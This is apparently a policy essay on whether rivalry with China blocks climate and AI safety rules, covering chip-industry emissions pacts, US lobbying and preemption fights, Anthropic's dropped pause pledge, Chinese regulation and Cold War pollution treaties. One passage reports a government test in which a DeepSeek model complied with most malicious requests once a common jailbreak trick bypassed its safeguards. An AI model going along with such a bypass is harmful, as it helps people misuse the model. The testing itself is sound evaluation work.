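The older members did not wait for China, but in 1999 they had little reason to, because companies outside the council made less than a tenth of the world's chips and couldn't gain much by free riding. Chipmakers also used the same gases and similar machines, so an improvement at one plant could work at another. They found ways to use less gas and installed devices that treat the exhaust before it escapes. Sharing these methods revealed little about chip design, and cutting emissions didn't make the chips slower or delay their delivery.

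It also helped that the council already existed. Its members had set it up in 1996 to deal with trade disputes, so they didn't have to create a new organization to agree on a climate target. Also in 1996, the American industry had begun working with the Environmental Protection Agency on the same gases. Companies probably preferred a target they had set themselves to one regulators might impose.

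The agreement covers only a small part of the industry's effect on the climate. The trade association SEMI (2023) estimated that chips made in 2021 would cause 500 million tonnes of emissions over their lifetimes, 21% of them from manufacturing. Much of the manufacturing share comes from electricity, for which the council has no target yet.

Frontier AI also has only a few leading developers, and they could share some safety methods in the same way. A technique for detecting whether a user is trying to build a biological weapon, for example, would help a competitor protect the public without making its models more capable. A rule that delayed a new model would be much harder to agree on, because a company that broke it would gain the lead the others had given up.

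## US rules and company promises on AI safety

American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation several years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about how a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind its Chinese competitors. Abiri reports that he had also prepared to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

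In 2017, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

### From Biden's order to Vance's speech

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration used chip controls to slow China down, but in 2023 Biden also ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report basic safety information to the government. So the officials who most valued a lead over China didn't conclude that they had to abandon safety rules. But reporting took little effort, and it never required them to give up much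 speed.

Lobbyists have also invoked competition with China to oppose AI regulation. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, described the tactic to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a campaign group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

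Much of the evidence that invoking China weakens support for regulation comes from people in the industry. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China and tell him "we need to beat the Chinese". He may be right, but he has reason to exaggerate his influence, and politicians have reason to agree with a rich donor when they meet. In California, opponents of SB 1047 also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

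David Sacks cited rivalry with China to defend Trump's decision in January 2025 to revoke Biden's AI order, which included a reporting requirement. He pointed to DeepSeek's new model and said Biden had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

Vance was less direct. At an AI summit in Paris that February, he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI for surveillance and propaganda, and warned European countries against working with them. But the harm he attributed to regulation was commercial and did not depend on competition with China.

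In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House their requests for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found that OpenAI used China to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked the government to override state laws on frontier models.

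Anthropic also wrote about maintaining American dominance and removing barriers to the use of AI. It put more weight on oversight than Google did, and wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

OpenAI's copyright request shows how far companies could stretch the argument about competition with China. Chinese developers may well ignore American copyright, so the limits could burden only American companies. But OpenAI would save the same amount of money even if China had no AI industry.

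### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The clause would have overridden all state laws written specifically for AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", in the words of LawAI, a legal research group.

Supporters of the moratorium often combined two arguments, that differing state laws are a burden and that the US is racing China. One lobbyist, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, said the country was in a race with China and that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The higher cost of following fifty sets of rules is a reason to have a single federal rule, which could be as strict as California's, but the moratorium didn't include one. Advertisements for the moratorium simply said "we can't let China get the upper hand". Competition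 with China would justify having no rules only if the rules were very burdensome. Scott Alexander's estimate of a few days' delay makes that doubtful for laws about testing and publishing safety policies.

The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Like the vote on the Byrd–Hagel resolution, this one concealed a real disagreement. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, so the count doesn't show how many senators rejected the China argument. Still, that argument was not enough to keep the Republican majority united, given worries about children, musicians and states' rights.

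Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the clause, has since drafted a national AI law. She promises it will help the United States win the global AI race, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Her draft would also give AI developers a legal duty of care and require safeguards for children who use chatbots, so she evidently doesn't think winning the race requires leaving companies unregulated.

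### Federal pressure on state laws

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating new language by November. That attempt also failed (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026), and Trump then acted without Congress. The table shows the main steps since then, most of them taken from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

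| Date | Federal action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money | No court ruling |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict | Still a proposal |
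| 23 July 2026 | Three Republicans and three Democrats introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state laws on frontier AI | In committee |

California had the most to lose from Trump's order, because it has passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But a president can't repeal a state law, and the administration has so far relied mostly on pressure.

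Colorado is the clearest case of a state backing down under pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new version dropped many testing requirements. The lawsuits probably helped bring about the change, though the legislature had already amended the law once and businesses had complained about it from the start. The original law was aimed at discrimination, so its replacement is weak evidence about rules for catastrophic risks.

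The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules with federal ones. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were good enough. States could not impose new duties on developers in these areas. The bill was drafted with three state laws on frontier AI in mind, from California, New York and Illinois.

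Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, now wants to let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Her position matters more than it did in July, because Democrats take control of the House in January. To pass a bill, they would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

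### A government that slowed its own companies

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order that would have invited AI companies to give the government their most powerful models for testing 90 days before release. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could be used for hacking. Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". About two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a version with 30 days instead of 90 (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

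The president gave the American lead as a reason to reject 90 days, then accepted 30 two weeks later. Neither China nor the lead can have changed much in that time, so he was willing to give up some of the lead for security. If the lead was six to nine months, as Sacks estimated, 90 days was between a third and a half of it, and 30 days was between 11% and 16%. The US would lose less of its lead than this in either case, because a company can train its next model while the government tests the last one. The programme is also voluntary, whereas Chinese developers face mandatory checks that Sheehan considers far more burdensome than either version of the order.

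The government soon went beyond the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes both cases and calls the result a de facto licensing system, although Trump's order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

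A country in a race can therefore restrain its own companies without falling behind. The American government took two leading models off the market for 19 days without asking China to do anything in return. Three months later, Trump was still describing the United States as ahead.

These cases are weaker evidence that rivalry leaves room for safety rules in general. Officials used export controls, so they may have wanted to stop an adversary from using the models, and a government that cared only about relative gains might do the same. Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop a company from training a better one, and a slowdown would have to do that. The administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November, according to The Information, so outsiders can't easily judge which risks worried it most.

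Trump doesn't object in principle to government power over AI companies. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A president can lift an improvised restriction whenever he likes, including when a company complains or a trade deal is at stake, whereas a statute would bind him as well as the companies.

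The FRONTIER Act would give the government a clearer power to stop AI development than it has now and less freedom to use it arbitrarily. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, even one that a company was using only internally. But the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

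### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised that if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, it would pause training of more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required.

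Two months earlier, Dario Amodei had told the Senate that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". That position is compatible with his company's promise to halt its own development under certain conditions, because the rest of the American industry would have kept running.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the same argument made about rivalry between countries, applied to companies.

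Anthropic's American competitors could overtake it fastest. Arbel and Tokson write that the leading laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month, while Sacks says China is at least six months behind. If Anthropic had paused for three months, it would probably have lost ground to OpenAI and Google long before a Chinese company caught up with the United States.

Congress can regulate Anthropic's American competitors. A law requiring every American developer to pause under the same conditions would remove most of Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise, even if China did nothing. China would become the main obstacle only if the pauses were long enough to threaten America's lead. Competition among American companies is a good argument for regulation, though companies that complain about "the race" rarely distinguish this competition from competition with China.

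Other companies have retreated from safety promises, for different reasons. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like ordinary commercial pressure. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons and gave a geopolitical reason. Two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI. The change also made Google eligible for more military work.

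In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The group counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories had such different aims that they probably signed for different reasons, so the count doesn't show how many think Anthropic should have kept its promise.

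The company's defence is partly reasonable, since a promise that it would have broken under pressure could have given the public false confidence. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable because it would apply even when stopping would hurt the business. If the company expected to keep the promise only while that was easy, it should have said so then.

Since February, Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down, which fits the reason Anthropic gave. In the emissions game, a state with moderate rivalry refused to cut emissions alone but wanted a mutual cut. Anthropic's public position seems similar. Its sincerity will be easier to judge if Congress passes a rule that binds all the leading companies and burdens Anthropic.

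House Speaker Mike Johnson prefers voluntary restraint. In September 2026 he said that AI companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they want to, but that a moratorium on development would mean "we will lose our edge to China". Seven months earlier, Anthropic had explained why a company might not slow down even if it wanted to, and Johnson's proposal leaves every company facing that problem.

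### Who gains from the argument

Companies have drawn opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China, and these tend to suit their businesses. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls "misguided" and thinks America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips and would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, wants tighter controls. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Congress that the country that put new technology into its armed forces fastest would win, and Scale received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China. He then started an investment fund that buys shares in energy and chip companies and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

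None of this proves that anybody is lying, since people often sincerely believe arguments that make them richer, and those arguments can also be right. Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

A better test of motive is whether someone accepts rules that don't involve China or would barely affect the US lead. Altman has a mixed record. In May 2023 he suggested to the Senate that the government license powerful models, but that month he also said OpenAI might leave the European Union if its AI rules were too strict, a dispute that had nothing to do with China. By May 2025 he was asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". China's models had improved by then, which might explain the change, but OpenAI also had a much larger business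 to protect. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined Andreessen Horowitz in launching a political fund that has raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda".

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, passes the test more clearly. He supported the ten-year moratorium, but in 2026 he worked with Trahan on a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years while placing new federal duties on the largest developers. He then sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which he says will "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States the global leader (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He apparently objected mainly to different rules in different states, and he probably doesn't believe that an annual audit would make the country lose its lead.

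Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, has also become more open to regulation. In September 2026 he disputed Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax". He suggested that companies work out their own rules and that Congress could then write some of them into law, so that violators would face consequences.

The China argument may have little influence on Trump's and Johnson's views of AI safety rules. Trump dismisses the danger, and Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were exaggerated. Someone who believes that has little reason to accept a burdensome safety rule, even if China adopted the same one. But Trump took the threat of hacking seriously enough to sign the June order despite his worries about the US lead.

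## Where China has held back and where it has not

China restrains itself quite a lot on both emissions and AI, mostly for reasons of its own. Mike Johnson assumed it would show no such restraint when he warned that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium on AI, and Trump assumed much the same about emissions when he said that China pollutes "with impunity". But China still has no binding cap on its total emissions, and its binding AI rules mainly cover what chatbots say, not whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

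### Emissions and coal plants

China's carbon dioxide emissions have barely changed since early 2024. According to Myllyvirta's *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (2026), they fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and by 0.5% over the first nine months. Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (2026) estimated a fall of 0.3% for 2025. The Global Carbon Project is slightly less favourable about the recent past, and expects emissions to fall this year after two years of slow growth, according to China Daily's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026). The estimates differ only slightly, and both imply that the rapid growth of earlier decades has ended.

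Some of this has little to do with climate policy. A slump in construction has cut cement and steel output, and the war in the Gulf disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. But drivers could use less oil because so many already had electric cars, which made up 67% of car sales in September. According to China's State Council, the country also added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. That is over a third of the capacity of all American power plants. By the end of October 2026, China had 1,330 gigawatts of solar and 710 of wind, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026).

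Trump's complaint about coal plants has a real basis, though. The 2025 figures below come from Patel (2026), *‘Rush’ for new coal in China hits record high in 2025*, and the 2026 figures come from Qin and Shearer (2026), *Built for backup, contracted to run*.

| Coal power, in gigawatts | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New or revived proposals | 161 | 90 |
| Permits | 45 | 8.6 |
| Construction starts | 83 | 25.4 |
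| New plants in operation | 95 | 30 |

China retired only 2.7 gigawatts of coal capacity in the first half of 2026. Permits have fallen sharply, but 274 gigawatts of new capacity, equal to 22% of the existing fleet, already have a permit or are under construction.

Most of the plants now opening won approval in 2022 and 2023, after severe power shortages. Changemakr's *China’s coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste* reports that blackouts and factory shutdowns hit roughly 20 provinces in 2021, mainly because coal was expensive. The government limited what power stations could charge, so many sold electricity at a loss and had little reason to produce more. Building more coal plants was a poor remedy, since existing plants could have met more of the demand if coal had been cheaper or electricity prices higher. But officials wanted spare capacity, and provincial governments,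 which approve the plants, wanted local jobs and investment. Qin and Shearer warn against reading the construction boom as a single national decision.

A new coal plant also doesn't have to burn much coal. An analysis on Carbon Brief found that additions to China's coal capacity did not predict coal generation. In the first half of 2026, the average plant ran for about 1,998 hours, or 46% of the time. Coal generation still rose by 3.4% in those months, then fell in the third quarter. In theory, the rise was avoidable, since Qin and Shearer estimate that the grid failed to use 360 terawatt-hours of available wind and solar power, while total demand grew by 258. Not all of that power could have reached the places that needed it, but part of it went unused because of a rule that makes coal plants sign annual contracts for 60–70% of the previous year's output, which reserves much of the market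 for them.

Energy security helps explain why China is building so much clean and coal power at the same time. China has its own coal, wind and sunlight, but most of its oil arrives by tanker. A government that fears a blockade will want electric cars, and it may also want coal plants in reserve. So rivalry with the United States probably affects Chinese energy policy too, but it pushes emissions both up and down.

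### Loose targets

China's main climate target for 2026–2030 is a 17% cut in carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. If the economy grows by 5% a year, it will be about 28% larger after five years, so China could meet the target even if emissions rose by 6% (1.28 × 0.83 = 1.06). That is the top of the 3–6% range that Myllyvirta gives in Patel's *Q&A* (2026). To keep its earlier promise for 2030 under the original method of counting, China would have needed a 23% cut, which at the same growth rate would have reduced emissions by about 2%.

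The government also changed how it calculates carbon intensity. It now reports a fall of 17.7% between 2021 and 2025, just short of its 18% target, while Myllyvirta calculates a fall of only 12% by the old method. The new figure includes emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making, which were falling anyway. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, from CREA, the research group where Myllyvirta works, finds that including these emissions can't account for the whole revision and accuses the government of meeting its target by changing past data. An American negotiator could reasonably cite this as a reason to insist on verification.

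Mathias Larsen of the London School of Economics is more sympathetic. Larsen accepts that the plan lowers several targets but thinks this reflects "sensible foresight" rather than a decision to give up on the transition. The plan also aims to raise the share of energy from non-fossil sources from 21.7% to 25% by 2030. The Chinese government has often preferred targets it expects to beat, so a weak target doesn't mean it expects weak results. But weak targets give other countries less to hold China to if its economy or politics change.

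China also appears to have promised less for 2035 than it is likely to do. In September 2025, Xi Jinping pledged that greenhouse gas emissions would be 7–10% below their peak by that year. This was China's first promise to cut its emissions rather than just slow their growth. Li Shuo told Carbon Brief that it was a "big psychological jump", though others called it too weak. Liu (2026), in *Q&A*, puts China's emissions of all greenhouse gases at about 14 billion tonnes in 2021. If they peak at around 15 billion, the pledge requires a cut of 1 to 1.5 billion tonnes. The International Energy Agency expects China's existing policies to cut energy emissions alone by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). The comparison is rough, because the pledge also takes account of the carbon that forests absorb.

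China's carbon market is similarly broad and undemanding. Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026) reports that it covers 3,680 power stations and factories, which emit 8.3 billion tonnes a year, more than 65% of the national total. Companies traded 235 million tonnes of permits in 2025 for 14.63 billion yuan. The average price was about $9 a tonne, while European companies were paying around €80 by the early 2020s. Chinese companies still get their permits free, according to Lexis China's *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market*, and the number depends on their output, so a steelworks that doubles production gets roughly twice as many. Eco-Business's *China’s carbon market set to introduce absolute emissions caps by 2027* describes a plan to set fixed limits for some industries, which would be a much bigger concession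 than anything in the market today.

China has therefore held back mainly where clean energy is cheap, creates an export industry or reduces its need for foreign oil. This restraint undermines the claim that American cuts are pointless because Chinese emissions will keep soaring. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a burdensome rule with little benefit at home.

### After the American withdrawals

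China did not obviously weaken its climate plans the first time Trump left the Paris Agreement, which suggests it was not waiting for the United States. It kept its existing target after Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, and in September 2020, six weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Xi promised carbon neutrality before 2060. Chinese coal approvals surged later, in 2022 and 2023, when the United States was back in the agreement and had just passed the Inflation Reduction Act.

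The second US withdrawal fits the theory better. China's 2035 pledge and its weak intensity target both came after it. In 2021 Xi promised that coal consumption would gradually fall between 2026 and 2030, but the government now wants it only to "enter a plateau" (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the US withdrawal "provides cover to China" for doing less.

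The US retreat may give China cover to do less on climate without being the reason it does less. China was already far behind on its intensity target before Trump returned to office, and its environment minister blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions. China was also due to submit a pledge for 2035 and write a new five-year plan at about this time, whoever was president. In *Will China Assume Greater Climate Leadership in Light of U.S. Retreat?*, Li writes that level emissions and cheap clean energy make ambitious targets easier, while a weak economy and a more hostile world make them harder.

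Comparing China's policy before and after an American withdrawal can't isolate the withdrawal's effect, because so much else was changing at the same time. Drafts of the five-year plan from before the 2024 American election would be better evidence, but China doesn't publish them. The Chinese record does rule out the simple theory that China slackens whenever the United States withdraws. A smaller effect is quite possible, since Chinese officials who wanted a stronger pledge lost a useful argument when the United States stopped making pledges.

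### What Chinese AI rules cover

China began to regulate AI seriously in 2021, with rules on algorithms that recommend content, and then restricted deepfakes. The most important regulation took effect in August 2023 and covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. A company must register such a system and put it through a security assessment before offering it to the public. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that testers ask the system thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subverting state power to age discrimination. The system must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. Companies must screen their training data in a similar way.

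Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material with both a mark that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, but only in a general requirement that the state improve its monitoring of AI risks. The government has also adopted rules on companion chatbots that it first proposed in December 2025. Graylin told Lindsay that officials consider virtual girlfriends and boyfriends unhealthy.

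These rules address real harms, but they do little about the dangers that worry people who want to slow frontier AI. The 2023 regulation exists mainly to protect the Communist Party's control over information. Its tests measure what a model is willing to say rather than its dangerous capabilities, which could be tested by, for example, having experts try to get the model to break into a network or plan the production of a virus. The regulation also exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could build a very powerful system and use it for its own research without the assessment.

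Chinese officials know about the larger dangers of AI. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version gives more attention to people losing control of AI and to models that help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But the law does not require companies to follow the framework.

Beijing could turn advice into rules fairly quickly. Sheehan describes how officials reuse the tools of one regulation in the next, and how years of meetings with companies have taught them about the technology. The government can already stop a model before public release, but it would need different tests and testers and would have to close the exemption for internal use.

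### Did regulation hold Chinese companies back?

Sheehan finds this history encouraging. China's best models were far behind American ones when the generative AI rules took effect, but they had largely caught up within two years. Sheehan attributes this mainly to plentiful researchers and large technology companies with money and engineers to spare, rather than to the rules. The government also helped by issuing narrow rules one at a time and leaving many details to technical standards that companies helped to write.

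This is good evidence against the belief that a country can't regulate AI heavily and stay competitive, but it does not show that the rules were harmless. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses. Nobody knows what the companies that didn't succeed would have built, and China might have caught up sooner without the rules.

The rules also apply at the point of release, where a delay sets a company back less technically than a halt to training would. Chinese companies were behind and could learn from the leader's methods, so the same delays might hurt a company at the frontier more, since it has nobody ahead to copy.

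Sheehan adds that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year, thanks to more capital and compute. China's rules were in force both while it was catching up and while it slipped back, which suggests that they affected its progress less than capital and compute did. An American safety rule much lighter than China's would probably have even less effect.

### Safety testing by Chinese companies

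Chinese developers do some safety work beyond what the law requires. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for risks and set up safety teams. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, much as Anthropic's policy does.

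In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety. Anthropic, the highest-scoring American company, got only a C+. These grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and Chinese companies may publish less because their government already inspects them.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The department had an interest in making a Chinese product look bad, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the gap is very large, and DeepSeek was operating legally in China at the time, so a model can evidently satisfy Chinese censors without being hard to misuse.

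Many Chinese companies also let anyone download their models. This helps researchers and small businesses, and Graylin counts about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. But users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and no government can recall it, whereas the Commerce Department made Anthropic recall two of its models in June 2026. Some companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, now keep some or all of their models closed, apparently to make money, though this also makes misuse easier to control.

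### The rivalry argument in Chinese

Chinese officials and scholars have their own version of the rivalry argument. Some say that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity, because the United States is ahead and is trying to keep China behind. The State Council put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. Fear of burdening Chinese companies was probably one reason, and officials may also have preferred the narrow rules they already had.

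The generative AI regulation changed in a similar way. The first draft, in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version only required them to take effective steps to improve the data's truth and accuracy, and it added the exemption for models that the public doesn't use. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Scott Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing's balance between control and growth shifts with how it sees its own technological position. When Beijing relaxes its rules because it feels behind, it is acting on the rivalry argument, just as American politicians do. But China kept the political tests throughout, so it will accept a delay for something it considers vital.

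Other Chinese leaders have used the rivalry to argue for restraint. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition between countries over AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. That position also suits China, which has fewer chips than the United States. On climate, Chinese diplomats mostly argue that fairness requires rich countries to cut emissions first because they have emitted more. This argument is about free riding rather than a rival's growing power.

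### Superintelligence or wide use

People who think Beijing is racing for superintelligence point first to its stated ambitions. China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong* AI. The word can mean "general", as in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "general-purpose", which would describe any modern chatbot. In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first, but offered little direct evidence that China had such a programme.

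The companies have been more explicit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The size of that commitment suggests that Wu's statement was not just meant to impress investors.

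Graylin thinks such laboratories are a minority, perhaps one or two, and that the government mainly wants AI that is good enough to use everywhere. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 supports this view, since it calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. Graylin also says that officials neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek before its models became famous, and then scolded Liang for giving such a good model away. If the government had been secretly racing to build AGI, it would presumably have monitored its best laboratory more closely.

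China's much smaller spending on AI is more ambiguous. It could mean that Beijing doesn't believe in a decisive prize, or that it can't buy enough chips to compete for one. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 favours the first explanation, since a government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably take every chip it could get. Graylin also describes a Chinese food delivery company that used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). If chip shortages ease, spending will be better evidence of what Beijing wants.

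The two aims also overlap, because factories and hospitals need capable models, so a push for wide use funds much of the research that a race would require. On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing is not now organizing its policy around superintelligence, though some Chinese companies would like to build it. This could change quickly. The government ignored DeepSeek until it saw results, and Chinese leaders would find it hard to miss American systems that sped up AI research.

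## Environmental agreements between rivals

China's restraint has mostly been unilateral, but rival states have also agreed to restrain themselves. In November 1979, six weeks before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. According to UN Today, 32 countries from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed it.

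### Acid rain

The main pollutant was sulphur dioxide, which comes from burning coal and oil. It can drift thousands of kilometres before falling as acid rain, and by the 1960s it was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. Norway and Sweden couldn't solve the problem at home because much of the sulphur came from other countries, and the big polluters didn't want to pay to protect foreign lakes.

The Cold War helped bring about the treaty on air pollution. *Combatting “Acid Rain”* describes an unexpected alliance between the Nordic countries and the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted visible results from détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s, and pollution was a safer subject than human rights or weapons. The UN commission that hosted the negotiations traces the treaty partly to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which East and West recognized air pollution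 as a shared problem (UNECE 2019).

The polluting countries signed because the treaty required very little of them. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, quotes a description of it as having "no numerical goals, limits, timetables, abatement measures or enforcement provisions". Members promised to share information, do research and monitor the air. Even this was awkward for the Soviet Union, which didn't want to reveal where its power plants were or host monitoring stations. But stations in neighbouring countries could measure the pollution that blew across the border, and in 1984 the members agreed to share the cost of collecting and analysing these measurements.

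### The 30% sulphur cut

Also in 1984, Sweden and a group of like-minded countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. Byrne credits this "30% Club" with shaming other governments into going further. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 made the promise binding, requiring members to cut either their total sulphur emissions or the amount that crossed their borders by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which could cut emissions near its western border without cutting them further east. The United States, Britain, Poland, Spain and Yugoslavia did not join.

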